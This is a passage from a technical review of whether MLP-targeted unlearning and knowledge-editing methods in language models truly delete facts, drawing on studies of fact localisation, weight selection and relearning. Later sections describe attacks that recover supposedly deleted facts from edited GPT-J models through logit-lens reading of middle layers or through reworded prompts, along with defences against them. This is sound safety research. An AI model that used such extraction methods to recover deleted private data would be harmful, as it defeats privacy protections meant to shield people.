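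Choe and colleagues trust the last test most and conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. A simpler explanation is that the model needs attention to work out which subject the question is about, wherever the fact is stored. A name usually has several tokens, and only attention can carry information from the earlier ones to the last. Meng and colleagues explained a similar effect in GPT-J this way. The Qwen results are a good reason to test an MLP-only method on Qwen before trusting it there, but they don't establish that attention weights hold the facts.

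### Several contributions to one answer

The score for an answer is a sum over layers, so several parts of a model can each supply some of it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, took such sums apart in Pythia-2.8b, using prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each component directly raised the score of each possible answer, and found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

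- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and add words associated with it, including "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and add the names of many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers at the last token also add many countries.

The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation support it. The question barely affects the subject heads. One of them still adds support for "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country.

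The relation heads and the late MLP layers would add much the same countries if the prompt were about the Eiffel Tower, so their contributions contain no information about the Colosseum and are not copies of the fact. The subject-specific information comes from the subject and mixed heads, which read a vector that earlier MLP layers have enriched. An edit to those MLP layers could therefore reduce several contributions at once.

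The relation's share should survive such an edit, so the model should still give answers of the right type. The washed GPT-2 XL's answer of "Denmark" instead of "Norway" fits this. If the relation's share survives, a washed model will also sometimes guess a common answer correctly.

Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written dataset and only briefly checked other models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They also counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. The mix of contributions probably differs from model to model.

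### How many facts could attention hold?

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study theoretically what the weights can store. They start with one matrix that stores pairs as a sum of products, as in the ChatGPT and Windows example. Such a matrix can return at most one exact value per column. But a language model doesn't need exact values, because the right token only has to score higher than every other token.

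This relaxes the limit enormously. Suppose each token has a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions, and no two inputs share an answer. With high probability, a $d\times d$ matrix can then store $N$ associations if

$$d^2 \gtrsim N\,\mathrm{polylog}(N),$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(N)$ is some power of $\log N$. Apart from that factor, capacity grows with the number of parameters, not the number of columns. For $d=1{,}600$, as in GPT-2 XL, there are 2.56 million parameters and 1,600 columns. A matrix this full has no direction reserved for any single fact, which is bad news for anyone trying to delete one cleanly.

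Nichani and colleagues also study a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. The researchers prove that the model can recall all of them if *either* the attention parameters or the MLP parameters number about $SR$, again up to logarithmic factors. Some conditions on the model's dimensions apply, and the attention layer always needs enough capacity to pick out the two relevant tokens. A separate lower bound shows that no design could manage with far fewer parameters.

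The proof for attention alone uses a mechanism very similar to the one Chughtai and colleagues saw in Pythia. The value and output matrices map "France" to all the answers about France, such as its capital and its president, and map "capital" to every capital city. Only "Paris" is in both sets, so it gets the highest score.

As the theory predicts, the number of facts that small trained models could memorise with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to their total number of parameters, across many model shapes. For one set of 1,024 facts, Nichani and colleagues could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer while keeping accuracy near 100%.

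In a transformer of standard proportions, attention has $4d^2$ parameters per block and the MLP has $8d^2$. If the same scaling held in large models, attention could store a very large number of facts. But the theorem is about capacity and doesn't show where training puts the facts in a 48-layer model. Nichani and colleagues leave that question open.

### Does each fact have a fixed place?

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a few MLP "knowledge neurons" hold each fact. LAW doesn't require facts to be that concentrated, because it treats the whole output matrix as one memory. But it works only if each fact is stored in the matrices it edits and can be retrieved with the chosen key.

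In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar instead of facts. They ran it on BERT, an older model trained to fill in blanks, with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "that" or "those". The search found one neuron shared by "this" and "that", and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words.

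The search works about as well for grammar as for facts, so we can learn little about facts in particular from its success. It also adjusts one of its thresholds until two to five neurons remain, so the small number is partly due to the method.

Niu and colleagues also gave ROME two stricter kinds of test, and it failed both. A model edited to make Rome the capital of Canada should also complete the statement in reverse, and a model edited with a fact about toothache should apply it to "tooth pain". They cite earlier work by Yao and colleagues in which edits carried over to about 90% of rephrased prompts, but to only 50% of questions that required using the new fact, such as naming the city of someone's new university. Niu and colleagues think MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

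The reversal test is weak evidence for that view. Models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often fail to learn "B is A", so failing the test after an edit may reflect how models store facts generally. Under either description, an unlearning method that deletes one pattern may leave others that express the same fact.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how often this happens with simple rewordings. They took several phrasings of each fact, found the knowledge neurons for each phrasing, and calculated

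$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{neurons found for any phrasing}}.$$

With a fixed cutoff, three search methods all classified 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b as inconsistent. These shares depend on the cutoff. But even the facts classified as consistent in LLaMA3-8b had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19, so most of their neurons were also found for just one phrasing.

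They then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. The table gives the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. The first three columns are scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Neurons erased | Forgot the original phrasing | Forgot other phrasings | Kept unrelated facts | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
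| For all phrasings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons found for one phrasing of a fact hardly affected the model's answers to other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings worked better on those other phrasings but badly damaged the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons are tied to queries rather than facts, and that attention helps select which neurons are used for a given query.

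Two phrasings of the same fact can activate different neurons, which is a serious problem for any method that assigns one key to each fact. It is less serious for the claim that MLP layers hold facts, because all of these neurons are in MLP layers and the two phrasings can still use the same output matrix. LAW also edits directions that span many neurons, so its edits may carry over to new phrasings better than erasing neurons one by one. Its own results on paraphrases were mixed, and its edits carried over much better on zsRE than on CounterFactual.

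Different memories can also share neurons. Chang and colleagues studied this in 2024 with whole memorised texts. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), they found that localization methods could identify neurons that contributed to a memorised text, but that removing those neurons often affected the model's memory of other texts.

Moving weights between models avoids some of the problems with searching for neurons. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on 1,000 sets of invented facts about films, written as roughly 10,000 training texts. They then named one actor in each prompt and asked the original models for a co-star, switching to the fine-tuned weights only at some tokens.

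Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt nearly restored the full score, which measured how often the right name was among the top five predictions. Using them everywhere except those two places gave a score near zero. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. A fine-tuned model can therefore retrieve the same fact in two ways. It can add the co-star while processing the actor's name, or look the co-star up at the last token, even if the original weights processed the name.

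The second route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In Gemma and Llama, Nief and colleagues traced most of it to attention output matrices and MLP layers in the last quarter of the model, well above the early and middle layers that MEMIT usually edits. An edit to those lower layers might disable the first route but leave the second intact, and tests on GPT-2 XL could easily miss this. The same two positions mattered when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, although each route was weaker alone. The models learned all of these facts during fine-tuning, not pre-training.

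Together, these studies are stronger evidence against the idea of a known band of layers and a single key than against the idea that MLP weights hold most facts.

### Facts and other abilities in the same weights

Wang and colleagues hope that facts and reasoning are "disentanglable" within the edited matrices. Facts are unlikely to be completely separate from everything else, since Niu and colleagues found grammar in MLP neurons and LLaMA3-8b's perplexity doubled after the erasures. It is more useful to ask how much erasing facts harms other abilities.

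Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) tested this by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. In every block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

During the special part of training, biology articles updated only the reserved weights, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with those weights switched off. This part made up 0% to 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. Models that spent more steps on it had internal states for biology that differed more from their states for other topics.

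Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to make each model forget biology, and compared the damage to other topics at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the model with ordinary training. With the third, it was 1.3 times smaller, but the margins of error overlapped. RMU, one of the two methods with a fourfold difference, is the closest of the three to LAW because it changes only MLP weights in three neighbouring layers.

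Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed the models in other ways, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate entanglement. It is still better evidence than comparing different datasets or unlearning methods on a single model. It also suggests that LAW starts at a disadvantage, since GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had ordinary training that didn't separate their knowledge in advance.

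But biology and history are both bodies of knowledge, so how thoroughly a model mixes them doesn't show whether it keeps its reasoning separate from them. LAW's scores don't show this either, because its reasoning average includes science questions. Deleting facts could have lowered that average even if reasoning were untouched.

### If MLP layers hold only the main copy

Even if facts are also stored elsewhere, LAW could still work if MLP layers are the main store, because removing the largest contribution may be enough to change the answer. There is decent evidence that they are the main store. When Geva and colleagues switched off early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the share of subject-related words fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.

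Made-up scores show what this reply predicts. Suppose "OpenAI" and "Google" are the only possible answers to "ChatGPT is developed by", and that three parts of the model contribute to their scores:

| Contribution | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers that LAW edits | 3 | 0 |
| Attention heads that link ChatGPT to OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Components that respond to "developed by" | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total before the edit | 5 | 2.5 |
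| Total without the MLP contribution | 2 | 2.5 |

Before the edit, the model gives "OpenAI" a probability of 92%. After the edit, it answers "Google", so LAW's accuracy test would count the fact as forgotten. The defender is right about the answer, but "OpenAI" still has a probability of 38%, and a hint in the prompt that adds 1 to its score would make it the answer again. If the attention heads had lost the fact too, the probability would be 18%, and the same hint wouldn't bring the answer back.

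The outcome also depends on how much more the main copy contributes than the other copies. If the MLP layers and the attention heads each contributed 2, the total before the edit would be the same, but removing the MLP contribution would leave "OpenAI" ahead by 3 to 2.5.

An edit can also overshoot. If it changed the MLP contribution from 3 to −1, the new contribution would exactly cancel that of the attention heads, and "OpenAI" would have a probability of 18%. On this prompt, the model's output would be identical to that of a model from which the fact had been completely removed, even though the attention heads still stored it.

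Real contributions are less independent than these. Attention heads that read an enriched subject would probably contribute less once the enrichment was gone, which helps the defender. But the weight transplants by Ko and colleagues suggest that much might remain. The model that received only the attention weights closely resembled one with the facts perfectly removed from every MLP layer, and it still had over half of the full gain.

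That share may be too high for facts learned in pre-training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through fine-tuning and found that the role of attention weights consistently changed more than the role of MLP weights. Most of their tasks tested skills such as arithmetic. If the same is true of facts, fine-tuning would store a larger share of them in attention than pre-training does.

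## Does aiming at the right weights make unlearning work better?

Changing the right weights seems to have little effect on whether a model stops giving an answer, though it may have more effect on whether the answer returns when someone asks in a different way or trains the model further. The best evidence comes from experiments that vary only which weights may change, keeping the facts and the training objective fixed. In these experiments, choosing weights with a method for locating facts often works no better than choosing them at random. Training only the MLP layers works about as well as training the whole model, which is reassuring for LAW, but it doesn't seem to delete facts more thoroughly.

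### Does causal tracing find the best layer to edit?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT edit, but they compared tracing results with editing results only on averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two sets of results agree for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

They took 652 CounterFactual facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to write a false answer into a single layer, and repeated this from the original model for nine different layers. Their score for an edit is

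$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that makes the new answer certain scores 1.

Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger, although they should have if tracing finds the layers that hold a fact and those are the best layers to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

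This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the poor results in that last layer. On paraphrased prompts, which are a fairer test, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues also tested a task closer to LAW's, lowering the probability of the correct answer without writing in a new one. For 489 facts edited with MEMIT, the choice of layers explained 92.5% of the variance, and adding the tracing results left that figure unchanged. So the choice of layers matters a great deal, but tracing a particular fact doesn't help to choose them, even when its tracing effects are concentrated in a few layers.

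Many of the 652 facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 still changed the answer. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do", and suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

This is a problem for deletion because if an edit to layer 6 stops the model from stating a fact stored in layers 16 to 20, the fact is probably still there.

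Much of the case for MLP layers still holds after this experiment, because Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers and did not compare them with attention. They also credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Their results do suggest that trying edits in different layers is better than relying on tracing when adapting LAW to a new model, such as Llama-2-7B, which Wang and colleagues had trouble with.

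### Fact-lookup layers and all MLP layers

Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final output. Guo and colleagues suspected that this method tends to give higher scores to components that carry an answer to the output than to those that retrieve it. Editing the components that carry the answer could suppress it in one format while leaving the fact available in others.

They therefore relied on the fact-lookup layers that their probes had identified in the athlete data, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B, and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. (MEMIT's layers in GPT-J, 3 to 8, are at a similar depth, since GPT-J and Gemma-7B both have 28 layers.)

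They then trained different sets of weights by gradient descent on the same combined loss. One part of the loss pushes the model away from the facts to be forgotten, and the rest preserves other facts and ordinary text prediction. In one task, the model had to forget which athletes play basketball while remembering which athletes play other sports. The table gives the results in percent. Attribution patching is a fast approximation of causal tracing, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

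| Weights trained | Basketball facts, original prompt | Other facts | Basketball facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

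Attribution patching looks perfect on the original prompt, but the same model still picked basketball 77% of the time when asked multiple-choice questions.

Training all MLPs is the closest test of LAW's restriction, although LAW changes only the output matrices in some layers and uses a different objective. Training all MLPs did far better on multiple choice than either tracing method. Compared with training the whole model, it caused slightly less forgetting and gave a slightly higher MMLU score, so restricting updates to MLP layers gained little.

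Training the fact-lookup layers gives the lowest multiple-choice score, 11%, but that may not be better than the 28% from training all the MLPs. Each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing about the athletes and guessed evenly would be right 25% of the time. A score well below that suggests the model had learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which was correct for every athlete in the forget set. The model with all its MLPs trained looks more like one that never learned the facts.

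The editing tasks avoid this problem because the model has to produce a particular new answer. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. In multiple-choice questions, models with edited fact-lookup layers gave the new sport more often than the others, by over 40 percentage points in the main comparison. They also did better than models with edits to all MLPs or to randomly chosen MLP layers. When the researchers instead reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, the choice of weights made little difference.

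On CounterFactual, editing the fact-lookup layers again gave the best multiple-choice results and changed fewer answers about neighbouring facts than the alternatives. This is good evidence that *which* MLP layers a method trains can affect how well an edit carries over to a new format.

The advantage over untargeted MLP training is less clear in the relearning test. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the forgotten athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the held-out facts returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%, so the 20% may mean that none of the held-out facts returned. But training all the MLPs, random MLPs or the whole network gave results "competitive" with the fact-lookup edits. On CounterFactual, no more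 than 7% of the held-out facts returned whichever weights were edited, so the test couldn't show which method was better.

Probe results were similar. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers. It did worst after edits to the fact-lookup layers. Some of that gap arises because causal tracing mostly selected late MLP layers in Gemma-7B, and changing a late layer can't affect the states of earlier layers on the same prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, training all MLPs, random MLPs or the whole model came close to the fact-lookup result.

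Another of their experiments suggests why limiting updates to MLP layers might help. Training could only switch weights off, about six million in all, rather than adjust them. When it could choose weights from anywhere in the model, it switched off 1.3% of those in the attention heads that extract answers, but only 0.10% of those in the fact-lookup layers. Damaging the extraction heads was apparently an easy way to lower the loss.

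An MLP-only rule prevents that shortcut but leaves another, because later MLP layers also help to write the answer. When training could change only MLP weights, it switched off 0.13% of the weights in those later layers and 0.15% in the fact-lookup layers. LAW could avoid both shortcuts if its band of layers matches the fact-lookup layers, but nobody has checked this for the models it edits.

### Can existing methods find the right weights?

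Guo and colleagues found their layers by manual analysis, and the athlete data has only three possible answers. Automatic methods are meant to find such layers for any forget set, but they have not done well in comparisons with random choices.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these methods on TOFU, using Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Each method ranked the columns of the MLP output matrices by their relevance to the forget set. One used the activation of the neuron that feeds each column, and the other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, used gradients. Unlearning then changed only the top 10% of columns.

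Such results are hard to compare because a method can always make a model forget more by damaging it more. Lee and colleagues therefore blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 proportions and plotted how much the blends retained against how much they forgot. A large area under the curve means the model can forget a lot before it loses other knowledge.

Random columns did better than all three methods on both models. On Llama, the area was 0.529 for random columns and between 0.491 and 0.525 for the others. On OLMo, it was 0.582 for random columns and between 0.508 and 0.542 for the others. Changing the share of columns or the training objective gave WAGLE a slight lead in area, but WAGLE still did worse than random columns in TOFU's comparison with a retrained model.

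Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, ran a larger comparison on another version of TOFU, again changing only columns of MLP output matrices. They scored each method by its gain in forgetting minus its damage to everything else. Choosing columns at random beat seven of nine selection methods under each of two training objectives, NPO and SimNPO. NPO makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model, and SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

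They propose choosing columns by what the planned update would do, wherever the fact may be. For each column, they use gradients to predict how a small step would change forgetting ($e_F$), the facts to keep ($e_R$), other protected behaviour ($e_P$) and unrelated text ($e_N$). The score is

$$s=\frac{e_F-\max(e_R,\,e_P,\,0)}{|e_N|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A column ranks highly if changing it should cause forgetting with little damage. On TOFU this beat random choice by only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO, whereas WAGLE trailed by 0.13 and 0.29. A poor choice of columns can evidently hurt a good deal more than a clever one helps.

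These scores can't be used to tell whether a method changed the weights that hold the facts, because nobody knows which weights those are in an ordinary model. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the weights before training. They generated training data from 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided the profiles into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights in an OLMo model with 1 or 7 billion parameters. Text about a group's members could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them.

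Three of the groups supplied the forget set, so 15% of the eligible weights held the facts to be deleted. The researchers measured a method's precision as the probability that a random weight from this 15% showed more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it, with 0.5 being chance. They scored the changes in several ways and reported each method's most favourable result.

The table gives results for email addresses in the 1B model. The oracle is a simple gradient method restricted to the right weights. Recall is the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

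| Method | Recall, facts to forget | Recall, facts to keep | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

The results for other details and for the 7B model were similar. SimNPO never scored above 0.516, although it often made the model forget nearly everything it was meant to forget.

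AlphaEdit, with its null-space constraint, is the closest of these methods to LAW, and LACUNA puts it at a disadvantage. LACUNA scatters the facts across attention and MLP weights, while AlphaEdit changed only output matrices, in layers 4 to 8. A rough calculation (not from the paper) shows how much this matters. Suppose that an editor can reach a share $f$ of the eligible weights and changes exactly the right ones among them. All the weights it can't reach tie at zero, so its precision is only

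$$f+\tfrac12(1-f)=0.5+\tfrac{f}{2}.$$

Those five output matrices hold at most about a tenth of the eligible weights in the 1B model, so even a method that targeted them perfectly would score only about 0.55. The same limit would apply to LAW.

AlphaEdit can change only some of the model's components, but that doesn't fully explain its low precision. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could change, and it was no better. Agrawal and Huang's tracing of OLMo for an unlearning competition at SemEval-2025 pointed to layers 0 to 5, but editing those or any other band of layers wouldn't have solved the problem, because LACUNA's random groups are spread over all eligible layers.

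AlphaEdit also damaged the facts it should have kept as much as those it should have deleted. Boglioni and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the model's internal states for questions in the same format. LAW could have the same problem, and its keys may overlap even more if it reads them at the last token.

Qian and colleagues later used the 7B LACUNA model to compare methods for choosing which weights to update, again limiting updates to MLP output columns. Most methods beat random choice. But a method called Projected Causal ranked first of ten when the training objective was NPO and eighth when it was SimNPO. The facts were in the same weights both times, so the best columns to change must depend partly on the training objective.

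With the NPO and SimNPO objectives, their own method did better on LACUNA than the strongest selection methods. But with a third objective, five of eight alternatives had higher average scores, largely because of how they handled birth cities. Revising the choice of columns late in training added little, with a median gain of 0.0025 on scores of around 100 for the third objective.

### What happens when the location is known?

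The results for LACUNA's oracle are the strongest evidence that targeting the right weights helps. The oracle forgot the most, kept nearly everything else, and leaked the fewest email addresses when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover them. They trained each unlearned model a little further on personal data outside the forget and keep sets, then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten details of 100 people. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many of the addresses, and SimNPO leaked fewer.

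The pattern was weaker for other details. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although its precision was close to chance. With MemFlex, the 7B model leaked no phone numbers. So a method can do well on this test without finding the right weights.

AlphaEdit's leaks are also hard to interpret because the method removed so little. The edited 1B model still got 63% of the email tokens correct before any further training, so some of the "leaked" addresses may never have been forgotten.

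A larger problem is that the oracle differs from SimNPO in its training objective as well as in which weights it updates. Isolating the effect of location would require running the oracle's objective on an equally large set of *wrong* weights, and LACUNA doesn't include that comparison.

Lee and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of this kind, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the TOFU facts to be kept. This is the ideal result, since the model has never seen the forget set.
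2. Choose a random 10% of the columns in the MLP output matrices and teach the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. Unlearn the forget set, changing either the same columns or a different random 10%.

The right columns had no reliable advantage. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average areas under the curve for right and wrong columns never differed by more than 0.007. Lee and colleagues made 16 comparisons, including TOFU's test against a model that never saw the forget set, and the smallest p-value was 0.31.

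The researchers also tried training Llama to match the ideal model's MLP outputs at every layer, in case the earlier training signal, which came only from the model's final output, might have been too indirect for choosing the right columns to help. The wrong columns could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

Unlearning didn't work very well with either choice of columns, though. When the model kept 95% of its original utility, the best average score on TOFU's test was −8.56. This appears to be the logarithm of a p-value. If so, the models were still easy to distinguish from the ideal one. Choosing the right location might matter more for a method that unlearned better.

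Updating the wrong columns also can't, in a sense, have removed the facts. The columns that learned the facts stayed exactly as they were, and training changed the other columns to cancel their effect. Anyone who could undo that change would get the facts back. The experiment therefore shows that you can't tell from output scores whether unlearning changed a fact's weights or compensated for them elsewhere.

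Qian and colleagues tested in another way whether knowing where a fact is stored helps unlearning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through two different sets of weights, apparently the model's own and those of a LoRA adapter (small added matrices that train while the original weights stay frozen). Their method for detecting which set held a fact was almost perfect, scoring 0.98 where chance is 0.5. They then tried unlearning each of 36 facts through each set.

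The adapter gave the better result for 35 facts, and the set that held the fact gave the better result for only 17. The low second count is less surprising if half the facts went into each set, as the paired design suggests, and one set is nearly always easier to unlearn through. The better set would then be the one that held the fact about half the time. The experiment shows that location can matter less than how well the available weights respond to training. Like the TOFU comparison, it scores forgetting minus damage and includes no relearning test.

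### Why the results seem to disagree

Most of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish changing an answer from removing a fact. Many different weight changes can produce the same answer, so a score based on the answer will usually make location look unimportant. Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues relied mainly on such scores. Location looks more important in the tests by Guo and colleagues and in LACUNA, where the model was tested with a new question format or after further training. An edit that only compensates for a fact leaves the original weights in place, and either change might let them affect the answer again.

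Accurate targeting could then help when the true location is known, and current methods may do poorly because they rarely find it. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports this view. It found that erasing MLP vectors known to encode a concept removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attacks, whereas existing unlearning methods barely changed those vectors.

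But the supporting evidence is limited. Of the relearning tests described here, only the one by Guo and colleagues compares targeted layers with random MLP layers under the same training objective, and the random layers did nearly as well. LACUNA has no matched control, although the true location of the facts is known. Lee and colleagues used a matched control but did not test whether the facts could be relearned.

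A fairly simple experiment could combine the two designs by taking Lee and colleagues' models, in which facts were unlearned through either the right or the wrong columns, and training them a little further on unrelated facts. If the deleted facts returned more readily in the models with the wrong columns changed, that would be direct evidence that location matters for removal, even where it makes no difference to the model's answer.

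## After an MLP edit, can the fact still be read inside the model?

The fact can often still be read inside the model, at least after edits with ROME and MEMIT, the methods most closely related to LAW. When researchers used either method to delete facts from GPT-J, they could still find a large share of the deleted answers in its middle layers. In a much smaller model, MEMIT made a memorised sentence almost impossible to recall, but a probe could still identify perfectly which texts the model had memorised. No published study seems to have tested LAW this way, so the conclusions about LAW here are based on results for ROME and MEMIT.

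### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream $h_l$ after a middle layer $l$ by the model's final matrix $U$. The resulting scores, $s_l = Uh_l$, show which tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to find "Marvel" and "Stark" at the position of "Iron Man".

Suppose an edited model no longer completes "ChatGPT is developed by" with "OpenAI", but the logit lens still gives "OpenAI" one of the highest scores at "by" after layer 18 of 28. Layers only add to the residual stream, so later layers must have outweighed the signal for "OpenAI", and on this prompt the edit has only suppressed the fact. The lens has no trained parts, so it can't have learned the answer from the researcher's examples.

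The right answer can appear among the 20 highest-scoring tokens by luck. A question about someone's native language has few likely answers, so the list might include the right one even if the model stored nothing about the person.

Failing to find a fact with the lens is weaker evidence than finding it, because the lens only detects information in the form that the final matrix uses. For example, after the ChatGPT fact is subtracted twice from the small matrix, the matrix returns $(-2,\,-1)$ instead of $(2,\,1)$. The lens would then rank "OpenAI" near the bottom, and anyone who looked only at the top would conclude that the fact was gone.

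### Deleted facts in the middle layers of GPT-J

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, seem to have been the first to test ROME and MEMIT in this way. They deleted 587 facts from CounterFactual and 454 from zsRE, one at a time, from GPT-J. Before the deletions, GPT-J could answer correctly for every fact, and each answer was a single token.

An attack counted as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates. This is a stricter standard for deletion than checking only the model's best guess. But it makes sense for private data, because a thief can try several passwords, and a phone number on a list of ten candidates is hardly private.

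Two of the attacks build the list of candidates by applying the logit lens to several middle layers. A third requires no access to the model's internals and collects answers to reworded versions of the question.

In the main experiment, ROME edited GPT-J to answer "dummy" instead of the fact, a target that Hossain and Kagal later borrowed. The edits worked well by the usual measures, and accuracy on other randomly chosen facts fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the lens recovered 38% of the deleted facts, and rewording recovered 29%. Even with a single guess, the better lens attack succeeded 18% of the time.

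Patil and colleagues then tried other goals for the edit, including three new ones designed as defences. The table gives the percentage of CounterFactual facts recovered with 20 guesses. The lens columns show results for the more successful of the two lens attacks.

| Goal of the edit | ROME, lens | ROME, rewording | MEMIT, lens | MEMIT, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 37.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
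| Make the right answer unlikely | 25.4 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 34.1 |
| Give a particular wrong answer | 99.8 | 20.1 | 98.8 | 36.4 |
| Defence: keep the answer off the lens's top list | 20.3 | 27.8 | 38.3 | 42.8 |
| Defence: make the lens's scores as even as possible | 2.4 | 27.9 | 39.0 | 50.8 |
| Defence: delete reworded prompts too | 60.7 | 29.3 | 61.5 | 41.9 |

The result for MEMIT with "dummy" is the most relevant to LAW, which starts from a similar MEMIT edit. The lens recovered 73% of those facts on CounterFactual and 89% on zsRE. LAW then modifies the edit and deletes more facts, so its recovery rates would probably be lower, but they would have to be much lower before anyone could call the facts removed.

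MEMIT may look worse than ROME partly because its edits were weaker. They did less damage to other facts, and on CounterFactual they raised the probability of "dummy" less than ROME's edits did. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers might make a model more vulnerable, but acknowledge that MEMIT's weaker edits could explain the difference.

The most successful defence, at least with ROME, was to even out the lens's scores. This cut the share of facts recovered with the lens from 38% to 2.4%, without much more damage to random facts. But the edit was optimised to make the lens uninformative, so the low recovery rate isn't independent evidence that the facts are gone. Rewording the question still recovered 28% of them, about as many as with no defence.

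The defence against rewording worked only when the attacker used exactly the rewordings that the edit had covered. Stronger edits reduced recovery, but they also lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and by 27.8 points on closely related ones.

These recovery rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived, because a list of 20 candidates can contain the right answer by luck. The main results don't include a model that never learned the facts, which would show how often this happens. The Pythia experiments showed that some components add many answers of the right type whatever the subject is, and the lens would pick those up too. Luck is less likely to explain the 18% success rate with one guess.

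### What a probe can prove

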